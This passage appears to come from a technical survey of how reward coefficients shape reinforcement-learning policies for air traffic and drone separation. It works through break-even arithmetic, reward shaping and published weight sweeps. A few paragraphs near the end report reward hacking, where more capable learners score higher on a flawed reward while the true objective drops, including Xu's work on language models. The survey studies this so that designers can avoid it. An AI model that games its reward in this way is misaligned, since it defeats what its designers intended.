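The penalty per step is 0.03 at 1 mile from the centreline, 0.22 at 3 miles, 0.63 at 6 and 0.94 at 10, where the airway ends. It rises fastest at about 4 miles and then levels off, so it increases little if an aircraft already 10 miles out strays farther. A separate bonus for staying inside the sector discourages this.

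Carvell and colleagues, who work on Project Bluebird, trained a single policy to guide two Boeing 757s through an artificial sector. Every 6 seconds, the policy could turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. At the end of each 30-minute run, it received 5 points for a correct exit, 5 for staying within the sector, and 5 for giving each aircraft fewer than 30 instructions. It received another 20 for achieving all three.

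They first trained a policy with the route term but no penalty for giving instructions. Over 100 test runs, it issued a mean of 113.0 instructions per run, or about one every 16 seconds. Many cancelled each other out, as the policy turned an aircraft left and then right to keep it on the centreline.

Carvell and colleagues then added what they call action damping, with a weight of 0.25. The penalty is largest when the policy gives an instruction and fades to nothing over the next ten steps, which is one minute:

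damping term = n/10 − 1 while n is below 10, and 0 afterwards

Here n is the number of steps since the last instruction. With this term, the mean fell to 14.5 instructions, a drop of 87%.

The second policy's reward added a bonus for giving few instructions as well as the damping penalty. The first policy gave two aircraft 113 instructions, well over the limit of 30 each, so it would have missed 25 of the 35 points available under the second policy's reward. Discounting reduces those 25 points to about 1.2 at the start of a run, slightly less than the penalty for one isolated instruction, so damping probably had the larger effect early in the flight. The bonus could have mattered more near the end. Training a third policy with the bonus but without damping would separate the two effects.

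The fading penalty also affects when the policy gives instructions, because the total is smaller when they come close together. Suppose an aircraft has to turn 70 degrees, which takes seven instructions. If they come at least a minute apart, each adds the full penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + ... + 0.1 = 5.5, and the total is 38.5. If they come on seven consecutive steps, each new instruction restarts the penalty at 1 before the previous one can fade. The first six add 1 each and the last adds 5.5, so the total is 11.5. After weighting, the penalty is about 9.6 for the spread-out turn and 2.9 for the burst. A flat penalty per instruction would be the same for both.

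The trained policy did give its instructions in bursts, including one of seven consecutive right turns. After training, Carvell and colleagues group these turns by freezing the simulation and querying the policy repeatedly, updating only the aircraft's assigned heading each time. They add up identical turns until the policy chooses to do nothing or to turn the other aircraft, then issue one combined instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees". This reduced the mean number of instructions from 14.5 to 7.2. A policy trained to directly choose turns of up to 90 degrees averaged a similar 6.3, but it had to learn to choose among 37 actions instead of five.

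These numbers come from a task that did not penalise the two aircraft for coming close to each other. For a second task, which included collision avoidance, Carvell and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for the route term, 0.3 for damping and 2.0 for safety. The aircraft lost separation in only one of 100 test runs, but the policy issued a mean of 81.2 instructions even after grouping. The paper's illustrated example, with seven grouped instructions, is far from typical. Instructions were frequent even though the damping weight was slightly higher than in the first task. The large safety weight may not be the only reason, because the task was also harder and the training longer.

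### Published settings side by side

The table below gives the ratio of each coefficient to the same study's penalty for lost separation, or to its penalty for an NMAC if that is the only event with a fixed penalty. The last row gives unscaled weights because that study's safety term has no fixed value.

| Study | Step | Event whose penalty equals 1 | Manoeuvre | Time, per step | Arrival | Route |
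|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittain and Wei | 12 s | Each step within 3 nautical miles | None | None | None | None |
| D2MAV-A | 12 s | Each step within 3 nautical miles | 0.001 | None | None | None |
| AAM-Gym | Not given | Each step within 150 m | 0.001 | 0.001 | None | None |
| Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden | 4 s | Each step within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically | 0.001 for speed, 0.01 for altitude | 0.001 | None | None |
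| Li and colleagues | 30 s | Loss of separation within 10 km | None | 0.002 or 0.02 | 2 | Squared distance to waypoint, unit unclear |
| Sharifi and colleagues | 3 s | NMAC within 100 m, ending the flight | 0.0001, plus 0.00001 for switching action | 0.0001 | 0.1 | None |
| Carvell and colleagues, with avoidance | 6 s | No fixed penalty; safety weight 2.0 | Weight 0.3, fading over a minute | None | Up to 35, including other goals | Weight 1.0 |

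Three of the manoeuvre entries use a penalty of 0.001, but its size relative to the other penalties differs. In D2MAV-A, 1,000 speed changes incur the same penalty as 12 seconds within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft. In AAM-Gym, they incur the same penalty as one step within 150 metres, which is far more dangerous. An aircraft in AAM-Gym also receives almost the full penalty well before it comes that close, because the closeness term is so large.

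Differences in step length can change which study has the larger time penalty. Li and colleagues' lower time penalty, 0.002 per step, is twice that of Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, but per minute it is only about a quarter as large (0.004 against 0.015). Li and colleagues also describe the penalty for lost separation in two ways, as applying once per step and as applying once per event.

In the reward used by Carvell and colleagues, the size of the penalty for an instruction relative to the safety term depends on how the two are compared. The damping weight is 0.15 times the safety weight. But the safety term approaches its full 2.0 only when the aircraft are almost touching. It is about 0.71 per step when they are at the minimum separation of 5 miles and the simulator predicts that they will come no closer. An isolated instruction brings a total penalty of 1.65 as the damping fades, equal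 to about 2.3 steps at that separation. This figure is roughly 15 times the ratio of the weights.

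## Why a small change in a coefficient can change the policy

The ratio of two penalty coefficients determines when accepting one penalty to avoid the other raises the return. If each step of lost separation carries a penalty of 1 and each speed change a penalty of 0.001, a speed change raises the return only if it cuts the expected number of steps of lost separation by more than 0.001. If a loss of separation typically lasts two steps, the speed change is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a loss by more than 0.05 percentage points.

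### What discounting does to the exchange rate

Discounting makes that threshold depend on how far away the conflict is. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 12-second steps, a penalty 20 minutes (100 steps) ahead counts for about 0.37 of its full size. The penalty for a speed change made now is not discounted, so to be worthwhile the change has to prevent about 0.0027 (0.001 ÷ 0.37) expected steps of lost separation.

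Waiting also reduces the effect of the manoeuvre penalty on the return. If the aircraft delays the speed change by ten minutes, the penalty lowers the return, as calculated now, by only 0.0006. Acting at once is therefore better only if it prevents about 0.0011 more steps of lost separation than acting later. Often it will, because a small speed change needs time to open a gap. But the advantage of waiting grows in proportion to the manoeuvre penalty, so raising that penalty encourages the aircraft to act later as well as less.

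Shorter steps strengthen the effect. With the 4-second steps that Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden used, 20 minutes is 300 steps, and a penalty that far ahead counts for 0.05 of its full value. To be worthwhile, a speed change would have to prevent 0.02 steps of lost separation, although each step is a third as long as a 12-second step. A designer who switched from 12-second to 4-second steps would need a discount factor of about 0.9967 to keep the same relative weight on near and distant events.

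The limit of 0.1 on AAM-Gym's total time penalty comes from the same arithmetic: a penalty of c at every step can never add up to more than c/(1 − γ). With a much larger c, flying on can become worse than crashing. Suppose a collision ends the flight and carries a single penalty of 1. An aircraft with n steps left then gets a higher return by colliding at once if

c × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) > 1

On a ten-minute flight of 50 steps, an aircraft scores better by colliding early than by completing the flight if the time penalty c exceeds about 0.025. The limit falls to 0.016 for a 20-minute flight and 0.01 for an endless one, so a coefficient of 0.02 would be harmless on short routes but would favour collisions on long ones. An arrival bonus raises the limit because an aircraft that collides loses the bonus. The problem disappears if aircraft stay in the simulation after a collision, because they continue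 to incur the time penalty.

Sharifi and colleagues' time penalty is far too small to cause this. But their penalty for missing the deadline is the same as for a collision, so a drone that is bound to miss the deadline loses little reward by colliding.

### Break-even points

A policy's expected return is the sum of its expected totals, such as the number of steps of lost separation and the number of speed changes, each multiplied by its coefficient. If only one coefficient varies, each policy's expected return plotted against it is a straight line. The goal of training is to find the policy whose line is highest at the chosen coefficient. A small change in the coefficient usually leaves the same policy best, but the best policy switches if the change passes the point where another policy's line crosses above it.

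In a hypothetical example without discounting, policy A never changes speed and has 0.02 expected steps of lost separation per flight. Policy B makes 12 speed changes per flight and has 0.004 expected steps of lost separation.

| Penalty per speed change | Return of A | Return of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.020 | −0.0052 | B |
| 0.001 | −0.020 | −0.016 | B |
| 0.00133 | −0.020 | −0.020 | Tie |
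| 0.0015 | −0.020 | −0.022 | A |
| 0.01 | −0.020 | −0.124 | A |

The break-even penalty is (0.02 − 0.004) ÷ 12, or about 0.00133. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.0015 crosses this value, and lost separation rises fivefold. Raising it tenfold from 0.0001 to 0.001 does not change the policy, and neither does any increase beyond 0.0015. A designer who tried only 0.0001 and 0.001 would see no difference and could wrongly conclude that the coefficient hardly matters.

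The best achievable return falls from −0.016 to −0.020 as the penalty rises from 0.001 to 0.0015, with no jump at the break-even point, so there is little sign in the return that the policy has changed. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general case, in which the best return plotted against the weights forms a convex surface made of flat pieces. The behaviour changes where these pieces meet.

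Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version of this, with language models in mind. If no reward changes by more than ε, the optimal return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.0005 to a penalty therefore changes the optimal return by at most 0.05. The best action has no such limit on how much it can change. A small enough change in the reward leaves a clearly best action in place, but when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change can decide between them.

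In air traffic, several actions are often equally good. For example, Brittain and Wei's 2019 reward is the same for steady and erratic flight when no other aircraft is near. Adding any manoeuvre penalty makes steady flight the only best choice there, whether the coefficient is 0.001 or a millionth. The best policy may therefore change most between a coefficient of zero and the smallest value anyone tries.

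In real traffic there are also policies between A and B, which can make the jump smaller. Suppose policy C makes 6 speed changes and has 0.008 steps of lost separation. B is now best below a penalty of 0.00067, C is best from there to 0.002, and A is best above that. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.0015 no longer changes which policy is best. The size of the jumps therefore depends on which policies the traffic and the available actions allow, which can only be found by experiment. One experiment in simulated urban air traffic measured a switch between policies.

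Randomness can smooth the jump too. Many training methods add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Xu proves that this makes behaviour change continuously with the reward, at the price of more random behaviour. In the two-policy example, if τ is the size of the bonus, the aircraft follows B on a share of flights given by

share of B = 1/(1 + exp(−(return of B − return of A)/τ))

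With τ = 0.01, that share falls from 60% to 45% as the penalty rises from 0.001 to 0.0015, and lost separation rises by about 23% instead of fivefold. But even at the lower penalty, lost separation is 2.6 times as high as under B alone. With τ = 0.0001, the switch is almost as sharp as with no entropy bonus. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* uses this value for its entropy coefficient, with the stated purpose of keeping the learner exploring. Its method applies the bonus slightly differently, so the comparison is only rough.

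### Compromises that no weights select

Now suppose the policy in the middle is D, with 6 speed changes and 0.015 steps of lost separation. D is safer than A and needs half as many speed changes as B, so some designers might prefer it to both. But no penalty per speed change makes D the best policy, because A has a higher return than D whenever the penalty is above 0.00083, and B has a higher return than D whenever it is below 0.00183.

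Among these three, D is on the Pareto front, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as the set of policies for which no other policy is equal or better on every objective. A weighted sum finds only the part of the front that bulges towards better outcomes. On a graph of speed changes against lost separation, D lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to B, where both are higher, so a weighted sum will not find it.

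In theory, choosing between policies at random avoids this problem. If each flight tosses a coin between A and B, the average is 6 speed changes and 0.012 steps of lost separation, which beats D. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that once policies can be random, every efficient compromise is optimal for some set of weights. But those weights don't determine which compromise the algorithm will learn. At the break-even penalty, A, B and every mixture of them have the same return, and slightly to either side, A or B alone has the highest return. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) say that weighted sums in general can leave the target ambiguous, that the solution can switch as the weights move, and that in practice these methods tend to concentrate on the extreme solutions. Tossing a coin would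 also give two identical flights different levels of protection, which would be hard to justify to a passenger.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this on a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, using a version whose front curves inwards. With 11 different settings of the weights, a weighted sum still missed compromises in the inward-curving part, while a method that tracks the whole front found most of them. The shape of the front may not be the only reason, because the non-linear Chebyshev formula also did badly, and both formulas lost some solutions they had found earlier in training.

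Policies with nearly equal scores can act very differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the submarine problem in which policies at neighbouring points on the front send the submarine to opposite sides of the map. In air traffic, two policies might produce the same delay and the same lost separation, but one might always slow the northbound aircraft and the other the eastbound ones. Both would earn the same reward, though the airlines on each route would care which was used.

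### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward term by the same positive number cannot change the best policy. For example, penalties of 1 and 0.001 give the same ranking of policies as penalties of 1,000 and 1.

Potential-based shaping, which Mollinga and van Hoof used to reward aircraft for opening a gap, is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add this term to the reward at every step and leave the best policy unchanged:

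F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. To see why this works, add up the discounted terms over a flight:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Each later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy starts from the same s₀, so every return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

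*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the potential at the end of an episode, such as a flight, must not depend on what the learner did, and that designers usually ensure this by setting it to zero. If a designer used the distance to the nearest aircraft as the potential and forgot this step, an aircraft would gain by leaving the sector when no other aircraft was nearby.

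Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term can change the best policy in some environments, so the designer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts the classic example of a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its trainers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A bonus for opening the gap to another aircraft, with no matching penalty for closing it, would similarly favour approaching and retreating repeatedly.

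The usual proximity penalty is not potential-based either. Any potential-based term gives the same total to two flights that start in the same state and end in the same state 50 steps later, because only the first and last states count. But if one flight follows another aircraft at 6 miles in between and the other stays 12 miles back, Brittain and Wei's closeness penalty subtracts about 2.8 from the first flight's total reward and nothing from the second's, ignoring the few steps spent changing the gap. Changing the penalty's coefficients can therefore change which policy is best.

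A coefficient on a potential-based term is much safer to adjust, but it still affects training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed of learning depends on the choice of potential. According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the best return available from each state, which leaves the agent less to estimate. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged for one learner in a fixed environment, whereas in most of these simulations the intruders are learning too and each aircraft observes only part of the environment.

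Adding the same constant to every step's reward is also harmless if all flights last equally long or never end. Otherwise it rewards or penalises time in the air. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 to every step to make most of the rewards positive. With a discount factor of 0.99, an aircraft that never lands could collect up to 10 in added reward, enough to offset ten steps of lost separation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer runs or delay their end. A designer can introduce such a constant by accident, for example by using software that subtracts the average reward from every step.

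### The policy that training finds

Training may not find the best policy. The learner estimates returns from a limited sample of flights, and estimates frequent small penalties much more accurately than rare large ones.

D2MAV-A, the system with the 0.0001 entropy coefficient, updates its network after each batch of 30 simulated runs of 30 aircraft, or 900 flights. Suppose the aircraft follow policy B, and each loss of separation involves two aircraft for two steps. A batch would then contain an average of 0.9 losses of separation and around 10,800 speed changes, and about four batches in ten would contain no losses. With no closeness term, the only penalties in batches without a loss are for changing speed, so the update pushes the policy towards fewer changes. Later batches correct this on average, but at irregular intervals. A closeness penalty would give the learner evidence about safety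 even in batches without a loss.

Early in training the balance is reversed. In the same paper's tests, aircraft choosing speeds at random got an average of only 10 to 18 out of 30 through safely, depending on the route layout. Lost separation is then common and dominates the return. Brittain and colleagues describe the effect in their simulations of air taxis over New York, where the learners made large gains on separation first and slowly improved on the smaller penalties afterwards. If a researcher stops training too soon, a small coefficient may appear to have no effect because the learner has not yet started to improve on that part of the reward.

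Changing the overall scale of the reward can change the trained policy, even though it cannot change which policy is best. If a designer multiplies every term by ten, the entropy bonus becomes ten times smaller by comparison, so the policy may settle on one action before it has tried the others enough. D2MAV-A also trains one network both to choose actions and to predict returns. Unless the software rescales the rewards, the loss for predictions grows a hundredfold because it is squared, while the loss for actions grows tenfold. A large manoeuvre penalty can also hinder exploration, because an aircraft that learns early to avoid speed changes may rarely try the one that would have prevented a conflict.

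The choice of learner can change the results considerably even when the coefficients stay fixed. Brittain and colleagues compared three learners with the same reward and traffic. The best, a version of D2MAV-A with separate networks for choosing actions and predicting returns, cut near mid-air collisions (NMACs) to about 1% in the training scenario. The original D2MAV-A, which uses shared layers for both tasks, cut them only to 24%, and a variant of DQN cut them to 47%. The 23-fold difference between the two versions of D2MAV-A is larger than the fivefold jump in the invented example. Different training seeds can add further variation.

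Carrying a tuned coefficient over to another system is risky. Mone and colleagues cite earlier research in which the rankings of reward functions under different learning set-ups were largely uncorrelated. They also warn that small changes in weight can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining. A researcher who retrains only once cannot tell whether the new weight or the training run itself caused the difference.

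Sudden changes can also come from improving the learner while the reward stays the same. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied rewards that left out or distorted part of what the designer wanted. For each reward, they varied the size of the network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable learners often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true objective. In some cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the score on the true objective dropped sharply.

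For aircraft, this suggests that a reward with too small a penalty for delay might work well until a better learner avoids conflicts by hovering. Under Xu's 2025 theory, such failures can arise because an incomplete reward scores good and bad behaviour equally, or nearly so, and therefore doesn't steer an efficient learner towards the good behaviour. Xu supports the theory with published cases and with experiments that perturb the rewards of language models. This extends the earlier work more than it tests it, because Xu's theorems describe what happens when the reward changes, while Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt changed the learner.

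### The same coefficients in heavier traffic

Traffic density changes how often each penalty applies, so it can move a break-even point even when the coefficients stay the same. Suppose traffic doubles and lost separation per flight doubles under both invented policies, to 0.04 for A and 0.008 for B. The break-even penalty for a speed change rises from 0.00133 to 0.0027. If traffic halves instead, and lost separation halves with it, the break-even penalty falls to 0.00067. At a penalty of 0.001, it is therefore better to manoeuvre in normal traffic but never in light traffic.

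That may be what the designer wants, since 12 speed changes prevent less lost separation in a quiet sector. It becomes a problem when an aircraft trained at one traffic density flies at another. A learner trained in the quiet sector could settle on A and never learn to resolve conflicts. In the busy sector it would have five times as much lost separation as B. Training on a mixture of densities should help, provided the aircraft's state indicates how busy the sector is.

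The closeness term further reduces the relative weight of delay, and this effect grows as the sector becomes congested. Brittain and colleagues' closeness penalty at 2,000 metres is 400 times their time penalty, so an aircraft that spends a tenth of its flight at that distance loses 40 times as much to closeness as to time. If heavier traffic keeps it there for half the flight, the ratio rises to 200.

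Few published tests isolate density. The D2MAV-A paper reports that performance stayed constant as the number of aircraft rose from 10 to 100, but the aircraft kept entering each route three to six minutes apart, so the runs got longer without the sector getting more crowded. Brittain and colleagues' harder scenario does not isolate density either. Its 678 aircraft are spread over five hours, or about 2.3 a minute, compared with 4 a minute in training, so its much weaker safety result probably comes more from unfamiliar encounters than from denser traffic.

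## Experiments that vary the weights and the traffic

Break-even arithmetic predicts that behaviour will switch at some weights and barely change at others. To test this, researchers have to train a new policy at each of several weights while keeping everything else the same. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM via A Unified Reinforcement Learning*, Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this for urban air mobility (UAM), the use of small aircraft to carry people and cargo at low altitude over cities.

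### Three terms over South Austin

Murthy and colleagues simulated 136 aircraft on fixed routes between ten take-off and landing sites in South Austin, Texas. The aircraft cruise at five levels, from 1,000 to 3,000 feet in steps of 500. Each can climb one level, descend one level or stay at its current level, but it cannot slow down or turn. A loss of separation means two aircraft come within 150 metres of each other. All the aircraft share one policy, which uses the D2MAV-A network.

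The reward adds three terms, for separation, noise and energy, each multiplied by its own weight.

The separation term gives every neighbour at about the same altitude a closeness score, which is 1 within 150 metres and falls linearly to 0 at 2.5 kilometres. The term adds up the scores, divides by 10, and subtracts the result, capped at 1, from the reward at every step. Losing separation carries no extra penalty, so a pass at 160 metres lowers the reward almost as much as one at 140.

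The noise term depends only on altitude. Murthy and colleagues estimate how loud one aircraft is on the ground directly below, then rescale the result to run from 1 at the lowest level to 0 at the highest. Their formula gives these values:

| Altitude | Noise of one flyover | Noise term, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 74.1 dB | 1.00 |
| 1,500 feet | 71.9 dB | 0.65 |
| 2,000 feet | 70.1 dB | 0.39 |
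| 2,500 feet | 68.7 dB | 0.18 |
| 3,000 feet | 67.5 dB | 0 |

The code almost certainly subtracts this term, although the paper prints it without a minus sign. As printed, the term would reward aircraft for flying low and making noise, but the policy trained on noise alone sent every aircraft to the top level, and Murthy and colleagues describe time spent lower down as a penalty.

The energy term applies only when an aircraft climbs, subtracting 0.05 for the first climb of a flight, 0.10 for the second, 0.15 for the third and so on. This penalty grows faster than energy use in the group's own model, in which every extra 500 feet adds about 5% to the energy used on a trip. Going from the bottom level to the top adds four times as much energy as going up one level, but ten times the penalty. An aircraft that repeatedly descends to avoid conflicts and climbs back also receives a larger penalty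 for each climb.

### Three sweeps

In each sweep, Murthy and colleagues set one weight to zero and varied the other two so that they always added up to 1. They trained each policy for 10,000 iterations and tested it in 100 simulated runs.

The sweep of separation against noise has ten settings, with the separation weight falling from 1.0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05. The ratio of the separation weight to the noise weight changes much more in some steps than in others. Going from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the ratio from 19 to 9, while going from 0.60 to 0.55 cuts it from 1.5 to 1.2. The sweep is therefore coarsest at the safe end, where an operator would probably choose the weights.

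Many of these settings did well on both separation and noise. With all or nearly all of the weight on separation, the aircraft spread evenly over the five levels. With a little more weight on noise, they flew high, descended to avoid a conflict, and climbed back afterwards. At a separation weight of 0.8 or less, the aircraft stayed at 3,000 feet even when conflicts persisted, and losses of separation increased.

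The trade-off between noise and energy was much stricter, because every reduction in noise used more energy. With most of the weight on energy, aircraft stayed at 1,000 feet for the whole flight. As the noise weight rose, more aircraft flew at 2,000 and 3,000 feet, and each policy tended to use a single level.

The trade-off between separation and energy use was mild. Aircraft stayed low by default and climbed only when traffic built up around them, so several policies had few losses of separation and few climbs.

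### Why the switch came at 0.8

The separation and noise terms have different scales, so a safety weight of 0.8 does not make safety count four times as much as noise. One neighbour inside 150 metres produces a separation term of 0.1, while flying at 1,000 feet produces a noise term of 1. With equal weights, one step at 1,000 feet therefore carries the same penalty as one step of lost separation with ten aircraft.

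We can estimate from the formulas where the switch should come. Suppose an aircraft at 3,000 feet meets one other aircraft, which is at the same level and heading straight for it. The first aircraft can descend to 2,500 feet, which is 152 metres lower and so just outside the range in which neighbours count. This removes the separation penalty but adds a penalty of 0.18 per step for noise.

If the aircraft could drop instantly and stay down only while the other was within 150 metres, the descent would raise the return at any separation weight above about 0.65. But changing level takes time, so the aircraft has to be low for most of the encounter. While the other aircraft is within 2.5 kilometres, its closeness score averages about 0.53, which makes the separation term 0.053. Descending for the whole encounter is then worthwhile only if

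separation weight × 0.053 > noise weight × 0.18

which requires a separation weight above roughly 0.78. This is close to the observed switch, although the agreement is partly luck. The estimate ignores discounting, traffic on the level below and encounters with several aircraft at once.

The same calculation shows how arbitrary the figure of 0.8 is. If Murthy and colleagues had divided the closeness scores by 5 instead of 10, the estimate would fall from 0.78 to about 0.63, with no change in the traffic or in anyone's view of safety. Another designer could reasonably reuse the finding that noise and separation are compatible up to a point, but not the specific threshold.

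The energy weight is even harder to interpret, because the energy term has its own factor of 0.05 and applies once per climb, while the noise and closeness terms apply at every step. With weights of 0.9 for energy and 0.1 for noise, the fourth climb has the largest penalty, 0.18, but then reduces the noise penalty by about 0.018 per step. This saving offsets the climb penalty after ten steps, and sooner for the earlier climbs. By this arithmetic, aircraft with some distance left to fly should go to the top level unless the energy weight is very close to 1.

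Murthy and colleagues instead report a gradual move upwards as the noise weight rose. Perhaps training did not always find the best policy, or perhaps the code scales the terms differently from the paper. Either would make the weights a poor predictor of another group's results. The relative sizes of the penalties also at least partly explain why the trade-off between separation and energy is mild. With equal weights, a first climb has half the penalty of a single step of lost separation, so avoiding conflicts carries a relatively small penalty nearly everywhere in the sweep.

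These scaling problems affect where each policy appears along the sweep, but not the measured outcomes, such as noise on the ground and the number of losses of separation. The conclusion that noise and energy conflict more than noise and separation do depends on those outcomes. It also makes physical sense, because climbing is the only way to be quieter and always uses energy.

### One policy per setting

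Murthy and colleagues do not mention training any setting more than once. Their 100 test runs show how much the results of a finished policy vary, but not how much the policy itself would vary with the training seed. One of their training curves suggests that the seed could matter. With weights of 0.1 for noise and 0.9 for energy, the reward stayed near a poor value for the first 2,000 iterations and then rose abruptly. If the reward had risen late or never, the run would have produced a very different point on the graph.

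Murthy and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of the ten settings, and the aircraft clustered at higher altitudes as the noise weight rose. Bad luck in a single run could not easily produce this trend, but it could move the apparent threshold, so 0.8 might have been 0.75 or 0.85 with other seeds. They plot the conflict counts for the sweep but give no table of values, which makes it hard to judge how sharply the counts rose.

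The entropy bonus may also have made the switch more gradual, and perhaps changed the weight at which it occurred. The bonus had a coefficient of 0.01, which is 100 times the value in the original D2MAV-A paper.

No policy in the sweeps had all three weights above zero. An operator who cares about noise, safety and energy would need such a policy, and the pairwise results do not show how it would behave. In the separation and noise sweep, for example, the energy weight was zero, so aircraft could descend and climb back repeatedly with no penalty for the energy used. Even a small energy weight would penalise that manoeuvre, and could encourage aircraft to stay high through a conflict at separation weights where they previously gave way.

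Murthy and colleagues also compared a round-robin rule, under which aircraft take turns, with one policy trained with weights of 0.95 for separation and 0.05 for noise, a setting near the safest end of the sweep. The rule produced 0.00 losses of separation per scenario and a waiting time of 93 seconds. The learned policy produced 4.30 losses per scenario and no waiting. If every loss involved a different pair, more than 6% of the aircraft lost separation in each scenario under the learned policy.

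The learned policy can only change altitude, so no choice of weights could have closed this gap by making aircraft wait. If the 93 seconds is an average per aircraft, the rule made aircraft wait about three and a half hours in total to avoid 4.30 losses of separation, or 49 minutes per loss avoided. A designer who considers that trade-off worthwhile would need to add holding to the policy's actions before adjusting any coefficient.

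### Other studies that changed a reward

Several other studies retrained after changing the reward, but they provide less evidence about the effect of any one coefficient. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* only compared training with and without the penalty that cut instructions by 87%, and it changed another reward term at the same time. The designers of a collision avoidance system searched over the penalties for alerts more systematically, but that system computes its policy from a model instead of learning it from simulated flights.

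*Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hermans, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows that changing a reward coefficient can reverse a manoeuvre. Hermans trained a policy to turn one aircraft away from a slightly faster one on a crossing path. Every 10 seconds, the reward subtracted 100 for a loss of separation and 5 for a turn, and added up to 1 for pointing towards the destination. With these coefficients, the aircraft learned to pass behind the faster one, which is the shorter way round.

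Hermans then added a bonus of 40 for passing in front, because some controllers prefer this. After retraining, the aircraft made two 10-degree turns the other way and passed in front, with 5.6 nautical miles to spare.

The bonus of 40 was far larger than necessary. Flying 10 degrees off course loses 0.2 per step, so a full 20-minute run at that angle would lose only 24. Hermans chose 40 to force the behaviour and did not test smaller values to find where the switch occurs. The second policy also came from a different version of the learning algorithm and trained on one crossing angle instead of eleven. The bonus is still the most likely reason for the reversal, because nothing else in the reward favoured passing in front.

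The thesis also shows that the size of the turns available to a policy can matter as much as a reward coefficient. Hermans trained two policies to pass in front of aircraft approaching from either side, with the same reward and for the same number of training rounds. One could turn by 5 or 10 degrees at a time, and the other by 15 or 30. The policy with small turns never became stable, while the one with large turns resolved more conflicts and did so in the intended way more often. Without this comparison, a researcher might have blamed the bonus for the instability. Hermans suspects that a random turn of 5 degrees changes the flight path too little for the learner to discover anything.

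Hermans split the learned value of each action into separate parts for each reward term, a method called reward decomposition. This shows a designer which term is driving a decision. It also showed that, in some situations, the learner wrongly predicted a positive future reward from the term for lost separation, which can only be 0 or −100. Errors like this can move the point at which the policy switches, even if the designer has calculated the break-even value correctly.

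*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) compares different kinds of penalty rather than different sizes of the same penalty. Its experiments, some of which involve air taxis, combine learning with a safety filter, which corrects actions that could lead to a collision. Of the penalties tested with the filter, the one that consistently produced the fewest potential conflicts also significantly reduced performance. This fits the usual trade-off between safety and efficiency, but does not show how changing one penalty's coefficient would affect either.

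Drone racing is a closer parallel to the South Austin sweep. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards each drone for progress, with a coefficient of 1, and penalises it for approaching opponents. The researchers varied the penalty's coefficient and, at each value, raced four drones against one another using four saved versions of the policy. Lower values made flight faster but riskier. The researchers chose 0.01, at which the drones kept competitive lap times and completed over 89% of races.

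That coefficient also multiplies the penalty for hitting another drone, so the sweep cannot separate the effect of early warning from that of a harsher collision penalty. A completion rate high enough to win races would also be far too low for an airline.

### When the traffic changes

Murthy and colleagues' sweep used one timetable, with the same routes and take-off times in training and testing, although they ran a separate test with stochastic traffic. A weight that works on that timetable might not work on a busier day. Two other studies trained or tested policies in different kinds of traffic without varying the coefficients, so they can show whether a trained policy copes with new traffic, but not whether a different weight would have improved the result.

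Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, studied drones climbing or descending through 16 thin layers of cruising traffic. The learned policy controlled only the climbing and descending drones, while the cruising ones flew straight. The reward had a single term, which subtracted 0.25 at every step for each intrusion, defined as coming within 50 metres of another drone in the same layer.

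In their first experiment, Groot and colleagues trained and tested a policy at each of six traffic densities. They compared it with a geometric rule that makes the smallest velocity change needed to escape a conflict. At 25 drones per square nautical mile, the learned policy had 0.0050 intrusions per manoeuvre, nearly twice the rule's 0.0026. At 300 drones per square nautical mile, it had 0.0245, 30% fewer than the rule's 0.0350.

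The results at intermediate densities are uneven. The learned policy had 17% fewer intrusions than the rule at 100 drones, but 12% more at 200. Real differences between the densities could explain this, but so could luck in training, so any single comparison between two trained policies calls for caution.

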